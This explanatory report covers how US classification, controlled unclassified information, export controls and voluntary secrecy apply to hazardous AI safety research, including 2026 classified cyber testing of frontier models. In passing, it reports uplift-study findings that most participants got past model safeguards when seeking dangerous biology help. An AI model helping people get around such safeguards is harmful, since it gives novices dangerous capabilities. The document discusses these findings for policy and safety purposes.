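# Information control for hazardous AI safety research: classified, controlled unclassified, export-controlled and voluntarily secret work

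## The four kinds of information control and how they differ

AI safety researchers study how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it, partly by deliberately looking for dangerous abilities. They test whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen or break into a network, and they look for ways a thief could copy the model itself. A successful test produces knowledge that others could misuse. In the United States, four kinds of control can restrict that knowledge. The government can classify it. An agency can handle it as controlled unclassified information (CUI), the official term for government information that is not secret but that a law or policy protects. Export-control law can require a licence before anyone passes it to a foreign person. Researchers or companies can also choose to withhold it. A project can fall under several of these tiers at once, and none is just a stricter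 version of another.

### What a single study produces

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift study, which measures how much an AI system improves people's ability to carry out a harmful task. The researchers gave biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some could use several large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), and others could use only the internet. The longest task allowed 13 hours. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, meaning right answers against wrong ones; the ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5.

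That number could draw a would-be attacker's attention by showing that the route is worth trying, even though nobody could learn any biology from it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this hazard but justify publication by arguing that concealment would leave the people who design safeguards uninformed. The argument is fairly strong for a headline result, since anyone could already try most of the models in question.

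Participants had to agree not to share the test questions. This secrecy protects the validity of the measurement at least as much as it protects the public. A few participants found questions from two of the public question sets posted online in full, and the team stopped collecting data on one of those sets early. A confidentiality agreement is enough for this kind of material.

The detailed answers are the most dangerous. One task asked for a multi-step protocol for constructing a novel biological agent, and a correct answer is much closer to usable know-how than any average score is. The researchers' platform logged participants' queries, and participants uploaded their notes, so a full record existed even though the published paper omits operational detail. If such a record contains technical data on an export-control list, emailing it to a colleague abroad may require a licence, even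 if no official has marked it.

A threat model describes who might attack, with what resources, and which obstacles stand in the way. Zhang and colleagues assume a novice who plays several commercial models off against one another, which is so generic that there is little reason to keep it secret. A government team might instead build its threat model from intelligence about an actual group. That intelligence would make the document classified, even if the biology in it were ordinary.

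The study also exposed weaknesses in safeguards, the training and filters that should make a model refuse dangerous requests. Of the participants with model access, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. Developers can learn from this overall figure that their protections fail. Publishing the exact wording of a successful request would let anyone repeat it until the developer fixed the flaw, so it is better to warn the developer privately and delay publication than to keep the wording secret permanently.

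Withholding the underlying record makes results harder to check, including the 89.6% figure. Zhang and colleagues used automated tools, including language models, to code what participants wrote. The 89.6% is therefore the share whose writing contained no sign of trouble with safeguards, which is weaker evidence than a count of people who asked for something dangerous and got it. The same coding found "LLM refusal" for 22.1% of the control participants, who were not supposed to be using LLMs at all. The coding may have been wrong, or there may be an innocent explanation, but readers can't tell which from the totals alone.

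Another team set different limits on what to publish. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a physical laboratory for eight weeks, some with LLMs and some without. On the main measure, 5.2% of the group with LLMs completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of the group without, which was not a significant difference. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing and authorised it, and the team made its analysis plan and code public. Two funders each had a representative on the board, one of them from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. No statute required any of this, and the researchers chose both the rules and the reviewers.

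### The same questions for each tier

A security clearance is a government decision, after an investigation, that a person may receive classified information. To see a particular item, that person must also have a need to know, meaning that their work requires it. A marking is a label showing which restrictions apply to a document or paragraph. A licence is official permission for a transfer that export law would otherwise forbid. Redaction is the removal of restricted passages so that the rest can be released. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) allows anyone to request records from US federal agencies, which may withhold only what falls under listed exemptions.

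| | Classified information | CUI | Export-controlled technology | Voluntary secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Government information whose disclosure could damage national security; also nuclear weapons information (Restricted Data), from the moment it exists and whoever produces it | A law, regulation or government-wide policy that requires or permits safeguards, for information the government holds or that others create or hold for it | Technical data, know-how or software that the export rules cover, when someone transfers it to a foreign country or person | A judgement that release would cause harm, or would hurt the holder commercially |
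| Who decides? | Authorised officials; for Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act itself | The agency, within categories approved by the National Archives | The holder judges first whether the rules apply; usually the Commerce or State Department decides on a licence | The researcher, employer, funder or publisher |
| Who may see the material? | People with a clearance and a need to know | Anyone with a lawful government purpose, unless a narrower limit applies | US citizens and permanent residents; other people if the transfer needs no licence or has one | Whomever the holder chooses, often under a confidentiality agreement |
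| What is the penalty? | Loss of clearance; prosecution under the Espionage Act or the Atomic Energy Act, among others | Whatever the underlying law or contract provides | Civil fines; for wilful violations, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | Dismissal, a lawsuit or loss of access; often nothing but reputation |
| How does it end? | Declassification, on a set date or after review; Restricted Data has no automatic date | The agency lifts the control, or a set date or event arrives | Lawful publication, or a change in the rules; a licence only permits a given transfer | The holder publishes, or someone else makes the same discovery |

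*Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, excludes from CUI any information that a private body keeps in its own systems if it neither came from an agency nor was created or held for one. An AI company's internal finding about a flaw in its own model is therefore not CUI, but if the company gives the finding to a government tester, the government's copy may be. An agency must judge a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request by that Act's criteria, and cannot refuse it solely because the information is marked CUI.

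The tiers overlap. When a contractor develops controlled technology for a federal agency, the technical data can also be CUI, since the government's register of CUI categories includes export-controlled information. Both sets of rules then apply. A British engineer on the contract might have a lawful government purpose for reading a file, which satisfies the CUI rule, and still need an export licence to receive it, even in an office in Virginia. Lawyers call such a release inside the country a deemed export. An American colleague with no clearance could read the same file but not the classified annex. An unauthorised disclosure does not lift the controls on CUI.

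All of this is United States law, the main subject here, and other governments divide the material differently. Britain has three classification levels, Official, Secret and Top Secret, and its "Official-Sensitive" marking serves some of the same purposes as CUI. European Union member states largely set their own classification rules, but a common regulation governs exports of dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civil and military uses. That regulation exempts information in the public domain and "basic scientific research". The research exemption is narrower than its American counterpart, which also covers applied research. However, the EU has no general deemed-export rule that would apply to a conversation between two colleagues in the same laboratory.

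### Why fundamental research stays open

The American approach to controlling research information took its present form in a dispute in the early 1980s, when officials feared that Soviet agencies were collecting military technology from American campuses. The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a panel under Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell University. The panel's report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found that substantial technology had been lost, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed very little to the loss.

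The panel proposed that university research stay free of all restrictions unless the technology met every one of four conditions:

- It was developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application.
- It had identifiable direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
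- The United States was the only source, or any friendly country that could also supply it had equally secure controls.

These conditions fit a rival state better than they fit the novice with a chatbot whom Zhang and colleagues have in mind. A novice can be dangerous without a near-term military advantage, and it is hard to say what "the only source" would mean when several companies sell comparable models.

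The panel recommended that the government consider classifying research that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. It also recognized a "gray area" of research that met all four conditions but did not warrant classification. A contract for such research could bar nationals of designated countries from taking part and give the funding agency 60 days to request changes to a manuscript. The agency could not order changes, and the university kept the right to publish. The panel wanted the government to keep a regular count of these restrictions and advised against using export controls for gray-area research. It also doubted that the voluntary system under which cryptographers submitted papers for review would work in many other fields.

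The panel had to apply some of these distinctions to its own work. Because it had received secret intelligence, it produced a classified version of its subpanel report for cleared readers. It assured everyone else that the public version fully reflected the main thrust of its findings, though most readers could not check this.

President Ronald Reagan made the principle policy in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, which excludes proprietary research, industrial development and production. The results of federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent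 possible". Where national security requires control, agencies must use classification, and they must consider whether to classify the research before they award funding.

Reagan's directive went further on this point than the Corson panel, which had accepted a limited middle ground of contractual restrictions. The directive replaced that middle ground with a choice between open and classified. The Los Angeles Times article *President Orders Less Secrecy on Government Research Data* interpreted the wording as an attempt to clear up gray areas such as the stamp "sensitive", which officials had used to keep foreign nationals away from unclassified work.

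But the ban on other restrictions applies "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and this exception has kept the argument going for four decades. Physics Today called it a loophole and pointed to the covering memorandum by Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, which preserved the agencies' power to control unclassified information where legislation gave them authority. Export controls rest on such legislation. COGR (2001), an association of research universities, overstated the directive's effect when it summarised it as excluding university-based fundamental research from export controls. The directive does not mention an exemption from export law, so researchers have to find one in the export regulations.

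CUI controls can rest on a statute, a regulation or a government-wide policy, but the directive's exception covers only statutes. Read literally, the directive therefore doesn't allow CUI restrictions without a statutory basis to apply to federally funded fundamental research. In practice, a contract can restrict publication, and a university that accepts such terms has probably taken the project out of the "fundamental" category. CUI has more than 100 categories, so neither side can always tell in advance where a result belongs. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, found confusion about what some categories cover and advised against using CUI to restrict fundamental research.

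Attempts to create a category between open and secret keep recurring. Agres reported in *Fight Looms Over Control Of U.S. Data* that the Reagan administration had decided against a new "sensitive but unclassified" category but had left the National Security Agency in the lead on policy for protecting such data. After September 2001 the worry shifted from Soviet engineers to terrorists, and the Congressional Research Service discussed prepublication review of sensitive but unclassified results in *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (2003). Such a category could be useful, because classification would shut most university biologists and nearly all foreign collaborators out of work that needs them, while a lighter restriction might keep them in. The objection is that officials can easily apply a vague label, with no clear point at which anyone has to justify it.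 Corson's 60-day limit and regular tally of restrictions addressed that objection, but the directive included neither.

Reagan's directive covers only federally funded research, so it doesn't apply to much AI safety work. The Frontier Model Forum and two private philanthropic funders paid for the research by Hong and colleagues. The directive would not have prevented those funders from making secrecy a condition of the grant.

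## How research becomes classified

Under Reagan's directive, an agency that needs to control research on national security grounds must classify it. A separate executive order, which is a president's formal instruction to the agencies, sets out how. The current one is *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009), which President Barack Obama signed.

Obama's order has lasted unusually long. The Congressional Research Service (2013) found that almost every change of party in the White House over the previous fifty years had brought a new order, and that some of these reversed the old policy. The White House has changed party three times since then. Yet in August 2026 the head of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives unit that supervises classification, still named Obama's order as the source of the rules, in ISOO's *Reforming the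 “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Other changes have been minor. Federal News Network reported that the fiscal 2024 defence bill included training against overclassification, the marking of information that doesn't need protection. In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to review their policies for the same fault.

### The four conditions

An official can classify information only if four conditions hold together:

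- The official is an original classification authority: the president, the vice president, an agency head whom the president has designated, or someone who holds the power by written delegation.
- The government owns the information, produced it, had someone else produce it, or controls it.
- The information falls into one of eight subject categories.
- The official judges that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

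The categories are broad, covering intelligence and cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction, military plans and weapons, foreign government information, foreign relations, and the safeguarding of nuclear materials. A test of whether a model can break into a power company's network fits the category for system vulnerabilities, and a biological uplift study can fit the one for weapons of mass destruction. The categories therefore exclude little hazardous AI safety research from classification, far less than the condition about government ownership or control does.

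The classification level depends on the expected damage. Confidential requires "damage", Secret "serious damage" and Top Secret "exceptionally grave damage". The order has no scale for telling these apart, so two careful officials could put the same test result at different levels. Officials must choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about which one applies, and must not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need to.

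The written record of this judgement can be brief, because the reason marked on a document need only cite a subject category. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2018), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery and maps, began to require more detail, including a written justification, a description of the damage disclosure could cause and an unclassified paraphrase of the secret. A paraphrase would be especially useful in AI safety, where outsiders may only need to know what kind of ability a test found and how confident the testers were.

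### Derivative classification and guides

Most people who put a classification marking on a document are applying an existing decision to new material, which is called derivative classification. Suppose an official with original classification authority has decided that a model's success rate against a particular military network is Secret. An analyst who repeats the rate in a briefing must mark that passage Secret too, and so must a colleague who repeats it in a summary of the briefing. Neither needs that authority, but both need training every two years and must identify themselves on the document. If the analyst combines several sources, the new document must stay classified for the longest period that applies to any of them.

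Agencies write classification guides so that staff apply these decisions consistently. Under the federal rule that FindLaw reproduces, a guide must list precisely which elements of information need protection, the level and reason for each, and when the protection ends. A guide for an AI testing programme might leave the programme's existence unclassified, mark the scores Secret and reserve Top Secret for the intelligence used to choose targets. Researchers could then discuss their general methods openly without having each sentence checked.

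Staff who follow a classification guide also repeat its mistakes. If the guide describes an ability as rare and dangerous, they will keep marking results Secret until someone revises the guide, even after commercial models have made the ability common. Agencies must review their guides periodically. The Federation of American Scientists reported that one such review cancelled 221 of 2,865 guides, about 8%.

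The Pentagon is now trying to automate part of this process. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes a memorandum of October 5, 2026, that gives the Air Force 180 days to deploy a limited set of AI-aided classification tools. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. In an earlier notice, the Air Force blamed outdated programs, used by hundreds of original classifiers, for high error rates and frequent overclassification. Because the notice was a request to industry for ideas rather than an audit, it is better evidence of official dissatisfaction than of how often classifiers make mistakes.

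### When harmless results become sensitive together

The order also allows classification by compilation. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items don't, and if that association or relationship meets the usual standards for classification.

Suppose a government laboratory has three unclassified documents. A technical report states that a certain AI model can usually break into one brand of industrial controller, without explaining how. A purchasing record lists the water utilities that use the brand. A maintenance plan gives the dates on which each utility will install a fix. None of these documents helps an attacker much on its own. A table combining them shows which utilities an attacker with that model could break into, and how long each will remain vulnerable.

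Under the implementing rule, eCFR's *Classification prohibitions and limitations*, an analyst can mark the table derivatively if existing guidance covers the link between a model's abilities and named utilities. If the table reveals something the guidance doesn't cover, the analyst must refer it to an original classification authority, who decides whether to classify it.

Classification by compilation is difficult to apply well. No single sentence is secret, so an author can't fix the problem by deleting one, and anyone who finds the three original sources can rebuild the table. Classifying the table still makes sense if the sources are scattered and hard to match, but it achieves little if an ordinary search finds them all.

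The best-known dispute over combined facts arose under the Atomic Energy Act, not the executive order. In 1979 a federal court temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing Howard Morland's article about the hydrogen bomb. Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI “Born Secret”?* that Morland had used interviews and publicly available information, and that the government said the danger came from concepts nobody had previously disclosed together. The government relied on the Act's rules for Restricted Data, which apply no matter who produces the information. Under the executive order, a compilation can be classified only if the government owns or controls the information, so a private researcher who builds the table of utilities entirely from public sources hasn't created classified information.

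### What changes inside a laboratory

A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work. This is a government finding that the organisation itself can protect classified information, and a federal agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. Officials examine foreign ownership and influence, and senior managers need personal clearances, which go almost exclusively to US citizens. A foreign national with rare expertise can sometimes get limited access, but not to Top Secret material. An AI team that recruits worldwide may therefore lose key members, such as the person who designed a test.

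Staff also need approved places and machines. They handle compartmented intelligence in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room with controlled entry and protection against eavesdropping, where personal phones are forbidden. Classified computer networks are separate from the public internet, and an official must authorise each system before anyone processes secrets on it. To test a large model on classified data, a team has to install it on an authorised system with enough computing power to run it. Big developers can get access through agreements with the Pentagon, which signed them with eight companies in May 2026 to deploy AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov. A small evaluation group would normally have to borrow someone else's system.

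Agencies further divide the most sensitive material into compartments, each of which requires separate approval even for someone with a Top Secret clearance. A machine-learning specialist and an intelligence analyst may therefore hold the same clearance but be unable to discuss their work, even if the specialist's work depends on a threat model that the analyst knows is out of date.

People who receive compartmented intelligence sign an agreement requiring pre-publication review. They must submit any later writing that touches on that intelligence before they show it to anyone without clearance. The obligation has no end date, so it still applies if a researcher moves to a university or an AI company. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ordered a former CIA officer to give up the profits from a book he had published without review, although the government did not claim in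 the case that the book contained secrets. The duty to submit covers more than the information the government may withhold.

Executive Order 13526 excludes documents under pre-publication review from its procedures for challenging a classification and requesting declassification. An author who disagrees with a reviewer therefore has to use whatever appeal the agency or the courts provide. Software may eventually speed up pre-publication review. According to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), an intelligence research laboratory has been testing AI models on real data, with the goal of using them for these reviews and for FOIA requests. Faster review would help AI researchers, whose results can go out of date while they wait.

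### How long the secrecy lasts

An original classifier must set a date or event on which secrecy will end. If no earlier date is suitable, the default is ten years, which the classifier may extend to 25. A test result classified in 2026 for the default ten years would stay secret until 2036, by which time the tested model would probably be of only historical interest. The test's methods and the weaknesses it exposed might matter for longer.

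Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically on December 31 of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them. Agency heads can exempt nine kinds of information, including information that would assist the development of weapons of mass destruction, impair US cryptologic systems or reveal current vulnerabilities in infrastructure. The most hazardous findings in biology and cybersecurity are therefore more likely than most government records to stay classified for longer than 25 years. Exempt records normally lose their classification after 50 years, though agencies can withhold the identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. An interagency panel must approve any extension beyond 75 years.

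Anyone can ask an agency to review a specific document sooner, but agencies do not always meet the deadlines. In August 2026 ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals waiting before the interagency panel, more than half of them because an agency had missed its time limit for an initial response or a final decision.

Government information stays classified after an unauthorised disclosure, and cleared staff must keep protecting it. But an agency can reclassify information it has officially released only if the agency head approves in writing and the information is reasonably recoverable without attracting undue attention. For material on the internet, the implementing rule requires the agency to consider how often people have accessed it and whether anyone has copied it, so a safety paper with thousands of downloads would be a poor candidate for reclassification.

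### Limits on the power to classify

Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. An agency can't lawfully classify a safety test result to hide the fact that the test was faulty, or classify a competitor's good score to protect a favoured supplier.

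These prohibitions concern the official's purpose, which makes them hard to enforce from outside. If a report reveals both a bungled test and a working attack on a network, an official has a valid reason to classify the part about the attack, but a reader without access can't tell whether that was the real reason. The order requires officials to mark which portions are classified and to use a classified annex where practicable, so the account of the bungled test should stay unclassified if they can separate it from the attack. People with authorised access may challenge a marking they believe is wrong, and agencies must protect them from retaliation.

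A second limit is that officials may not classify basic scientific research information that is "not clearly related to the national security". A general theorem about how neural networks learn should be safe from classification. A measurement of how well a named model plans an attack on an electricity grid is probably not basic research, and it clearly relates to national security. This limit therefore protects theoretical alignment research much better than dangerous-capability testing.

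An agency can also classify an unmarked document after someone requests it under FOIA, if the government hasn't already released it. The agency head, the deputy or a designated senior official must take part personally in the decision on each document, or direct it. Outsiders therefore can't assume that an unmarked government evaluation will stay unclassified after they request it.

### When the rules reach a private AI safety group

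Research most often becomes classified through a contract. If an agency pays a company or nonprofit to produce an assessment, the work is "produced for" the government and can be classified even if private employees did all of it. Classified contracts include instructions on which parts need protection. A contractor, licensee or federal grantee who produces information and believes it requires classification must protect it and send it promptly to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A grant-funded team that unexpectedly found a new way to attack a hospital network could have this duty even if it never sought classified work.

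Contracts can also affect what a group tells legislators. *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (FedScoop) describes an executive order that requires contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress and follow its instructions about what to withhold. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional". Until a court settles the matter, an evaluator that wants to brief Congress freely has a reason to be wary of both classified and unclassified government contracts.

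A private group also comes under the classification rules when it uses classified source material. If an agency lends a developer a secret set of test targets, the developer still owns its model and may publish the model's scores on public tests, but a report that reveals the targets has the same classification as the targets. The same is true of a report that reveals a classified threshold, such as the one agencies set for covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409. A former official at a private institute can also bring an otherwise independent paper under the rules by including classified information they remember.

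The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government impose secrecy on inventions through the patent system, even if the work involved no government contract or classified sources. Patent officials show applications that might affect national security to defence and other designated agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent commissioner must order the applicant to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly. Wilful disclosure can bring up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the applicant may lose the right to a patent. Applicants can claim compensation for any damage the order causes.

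In 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order under the Act after applying to patent an encryption device. The government withdrew the order within months, after protests. A comparable case in AI safety might involve a patent application for hardware that prevents the theft of model weights. The Act matters little to most safety researchers, probably because they publish their methods without seeking patents, so the patent office has no application to restrict.

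Outside these situations, an independent finding normally stays unclassified, however dangerous, because the government neither owns nor controls it. Zhang and Henderson describe ordinary classified information as "born in the open", meaning the government must act to make it secret. Under the rules for cleared contractors, work they do on their own account can likewise be classified only if it incorporates classified information they have already received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. If a team uses its own money and public sources to find a dangerous ability in a commercial model, the finding meets neither condition.

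The government can still classify its own work on the same subject. If the team sends its findings to an agency, officials may add intelligence about who could exploit them and mark the resulting analysis Secret. That marking doesn't give them authority over the team's original report. The same fact can then appear in a secret government file and on a public website, and cleared officials may be unable to confirm that the website is right.

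Under Britain's Official, Secret and Top Secret scheme, everything UK AISI creates is at least Official because the institute is part of a government department. No specially authorised person has to make an original classification decision. Staff choose the level based on the likely harm and the capability of the people who might seek the information. Most model evaluations can remain Official, with a "Sensitive" marking to limit circulation, while work based on secret intelligence moves to Secret or Top Secret, which require separate computers and deeper vetting. Official information isn't automatically public, but the institute can approve it for publication without a formal declassification. If the institute shares an Official report with the US government, American officials may classify it, because Executive Order 13526 presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information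 causes damage.

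## Classified testing of frontier models since June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed federal agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The government can classify the tests it designs and the scores it records, but the ordinary classification rules don't let it classify the models themselves, because companies train them with their own money.

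### What the order requires

The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

A benchmark is a set of tasks that testers give to different models to compare their results. The agencies also had to decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The order does not set that threshold and assigns the determination to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The director must consult several officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy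 from the White House, and the president's science adviser.

The order's wording leaves some doubt about how far the NSA director's power extends. The sentence that assigns "such a determination" to the director comes straight after the instruction to set a threshold, so it could mean only that the director sets the threshold, while someone else may decide whether a particular model meets it. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads the order as giving the director both jobs. It probably works that way in practice, since the people who run a secret test are well placed to apply it.

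Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities. The public may get access later than these partners.

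Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to claim a right in court, so a developer that disputes a designation, or a hospital that officials reject as a partner, can't sue under the order itself.

In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. It also pointed out that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would attract attackers. The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help a novice grow a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order's threshold.

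### What the order leaves unclassified

In section 3 the word "classified" applies only to the benchmarking process. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for the government's records, relies on this in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) to argue that the order makes secret only the method for deciding whether a model is covered, and doesn't contemplate classifying the 30-day access period or the selection of partners.

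The text supports that reading, but an official with classification authority could classify the framework separately under Executive Order 13526 if it met the usual conditions.

In August nobody in the White House claimed to have classified the framework. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) cites an Axios report in which an unnamed official said on August 3 that the framework was complete but declined to describe it. The official reportedly said the White House had no duty to "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified. Agencies do keep many unclassified documents to themselves, but they need an exemption to withhold one that someone requests under FOIA.

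### How testing moved out of public view

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. Its parent institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier developer.

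In May 2026, before Trump signed the order, CAISI made agreements that allowed classified testing. Classified work lets testers use attack scenarios based on intelligence and bring in specialists who can't discuss their methods elsewhere. It also makes the results harder to publish, because a report may reveal something about the scenarios.

CAISI reportedly received an instruction in June to stop publishing its assessments. The halt is better documented than the instruction. An Associated Press report, which El Comercio ran as *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, confirms that the unit stopped making its research public and that in August Congress began asking why. By then the unit had no permanent head. It had dismissed one director within days of hiring them in April, and the replacement resigned a few months later. Its annual budget was $10 million, about an eighth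 of its British counterpart's. Officials have since renamed it CAISSI, adding "superintelligence" to its name.

Understaffing alone might lead the unit to publish less, but it wouldn't explain a sudden stop well. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials there might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions. Deciding not to publish a report doesn't classify it, and anyone may request an unpublished CAISI assessment under FOIA.

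Officials met AI companies on August 4 to go through the new framework. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) calls the meeting a preview and names Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among those present. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the companies had come to review the current draft, although the White House had announced a day earlier that the framework was complete. She also reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

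According to leaked details reported by Fortune (2026), the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either of the last two conditions. These conditions may loosely describe the classified cyber threshold, or the framework may use a broader test than the order. Officials also reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testers would then examine roughly what customers will use, but a developer that learned of a serious flaw would have only weeks to fix it before the planned release.

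The Daily Signal's sources indicated that the administration was considering extending testing to open models, whose weights anyone can download. Excluding them would leave a large gap, because a company can't recall copies of an open model if testers missed something, whereas it can restrict a closed model after launch.

The administration also reportedly asked laboratories to give US agencies access to new models before giving it to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The order would have the same effect if UK AISI counts as one of the "other trusted partners", because the government's 30 days come before the partners' access. Protect Democracy's complaint calls the 30 days "exclusive access", which is a reasonable inference but not the order's wording. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) raises the possibility that the framework rules out sharing models with foreign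 governments at all.

British testers would get the models up to 30 days late under a delay and not at all under a ban. Either would remove a useful check on the American results. UK AISI has more money than CAISI and is one of the few public bodies able to run comparable tests. If the two reached different conclusions about the same model, each would have reason to look for mistakes in its own work.

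### Can companies refuse?

The public has a stronger claim to see the rules if companies can't refuse them in practice. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later in June, OpenAI limited its new models to partners that the government had vetted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says these events confirmed that the order had created an involuntary licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

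An article in Just Security emphasises the legal limits instead. The order doesn't invoke a statute that would permit licensing, and the article predicts that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose licensing without one. Both views can be right, because a company that fears what else the government might do may comply with a request that no court would enforce, and then no court examines the request.

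Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the voluntary arrangement with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A statute could give the review a clear legal basis. It would also make secrecy about the threshold harder to defend, since companies would face penalties under a standard that the public couldn't read.

### The lawsuit and the 30 withheld records

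On August 7, Protect Democracy sent a *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asking for the complete text of the framework within 20 business days. It also asked for the legal authority, participants and terms of participation for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that agencies set up under the same order. The request expressly excluded the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

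The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. On September 1 Protect Democracy sued that office, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. It argued that the information would be out of date within weeks, because officials apply the rules again to each new model. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) also raises a concern about favouritism, citing the administration's record of rewarding and punishing particular companies.

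The parties reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but the government then declined to produce the key documents. In a letter of October 30, it withheld all 30 records (60 pages) that the search had found. With the letter, it sent a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld document and the grounds for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the fullest account.

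| Records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24, 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories identifying trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The dates show that officials were clearing partners for early access more than a month before they finished the framework. The index has no entry for GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, so either no such document exists or the search didn't find it.

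Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified. The claim is hard to reconcile with the official's August statement that the framework was unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or the government may have classified the document after the request arrived, as Executive Order 13526 allows. The letter refers to "grave damage to national security", which doesn't match the wording of any of the three classification levels. This may just be careless drafting, but it leaves the classification level unclear.

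If officials classified the partners' names before messaging the laboratories, each laboratory needed a cleared recipient on an approved system. If they classified the names afterwards, employees without clearances may already have read them.

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about threats and defences that companies share with the government. The Act might cover a company's report of a software flaw, but it applies less naturally to rules that the government drew up itself. Protect Democracy wanted the records partly so that Congress could decide whether to renew the Act, whose protections were due to expire on September 30.

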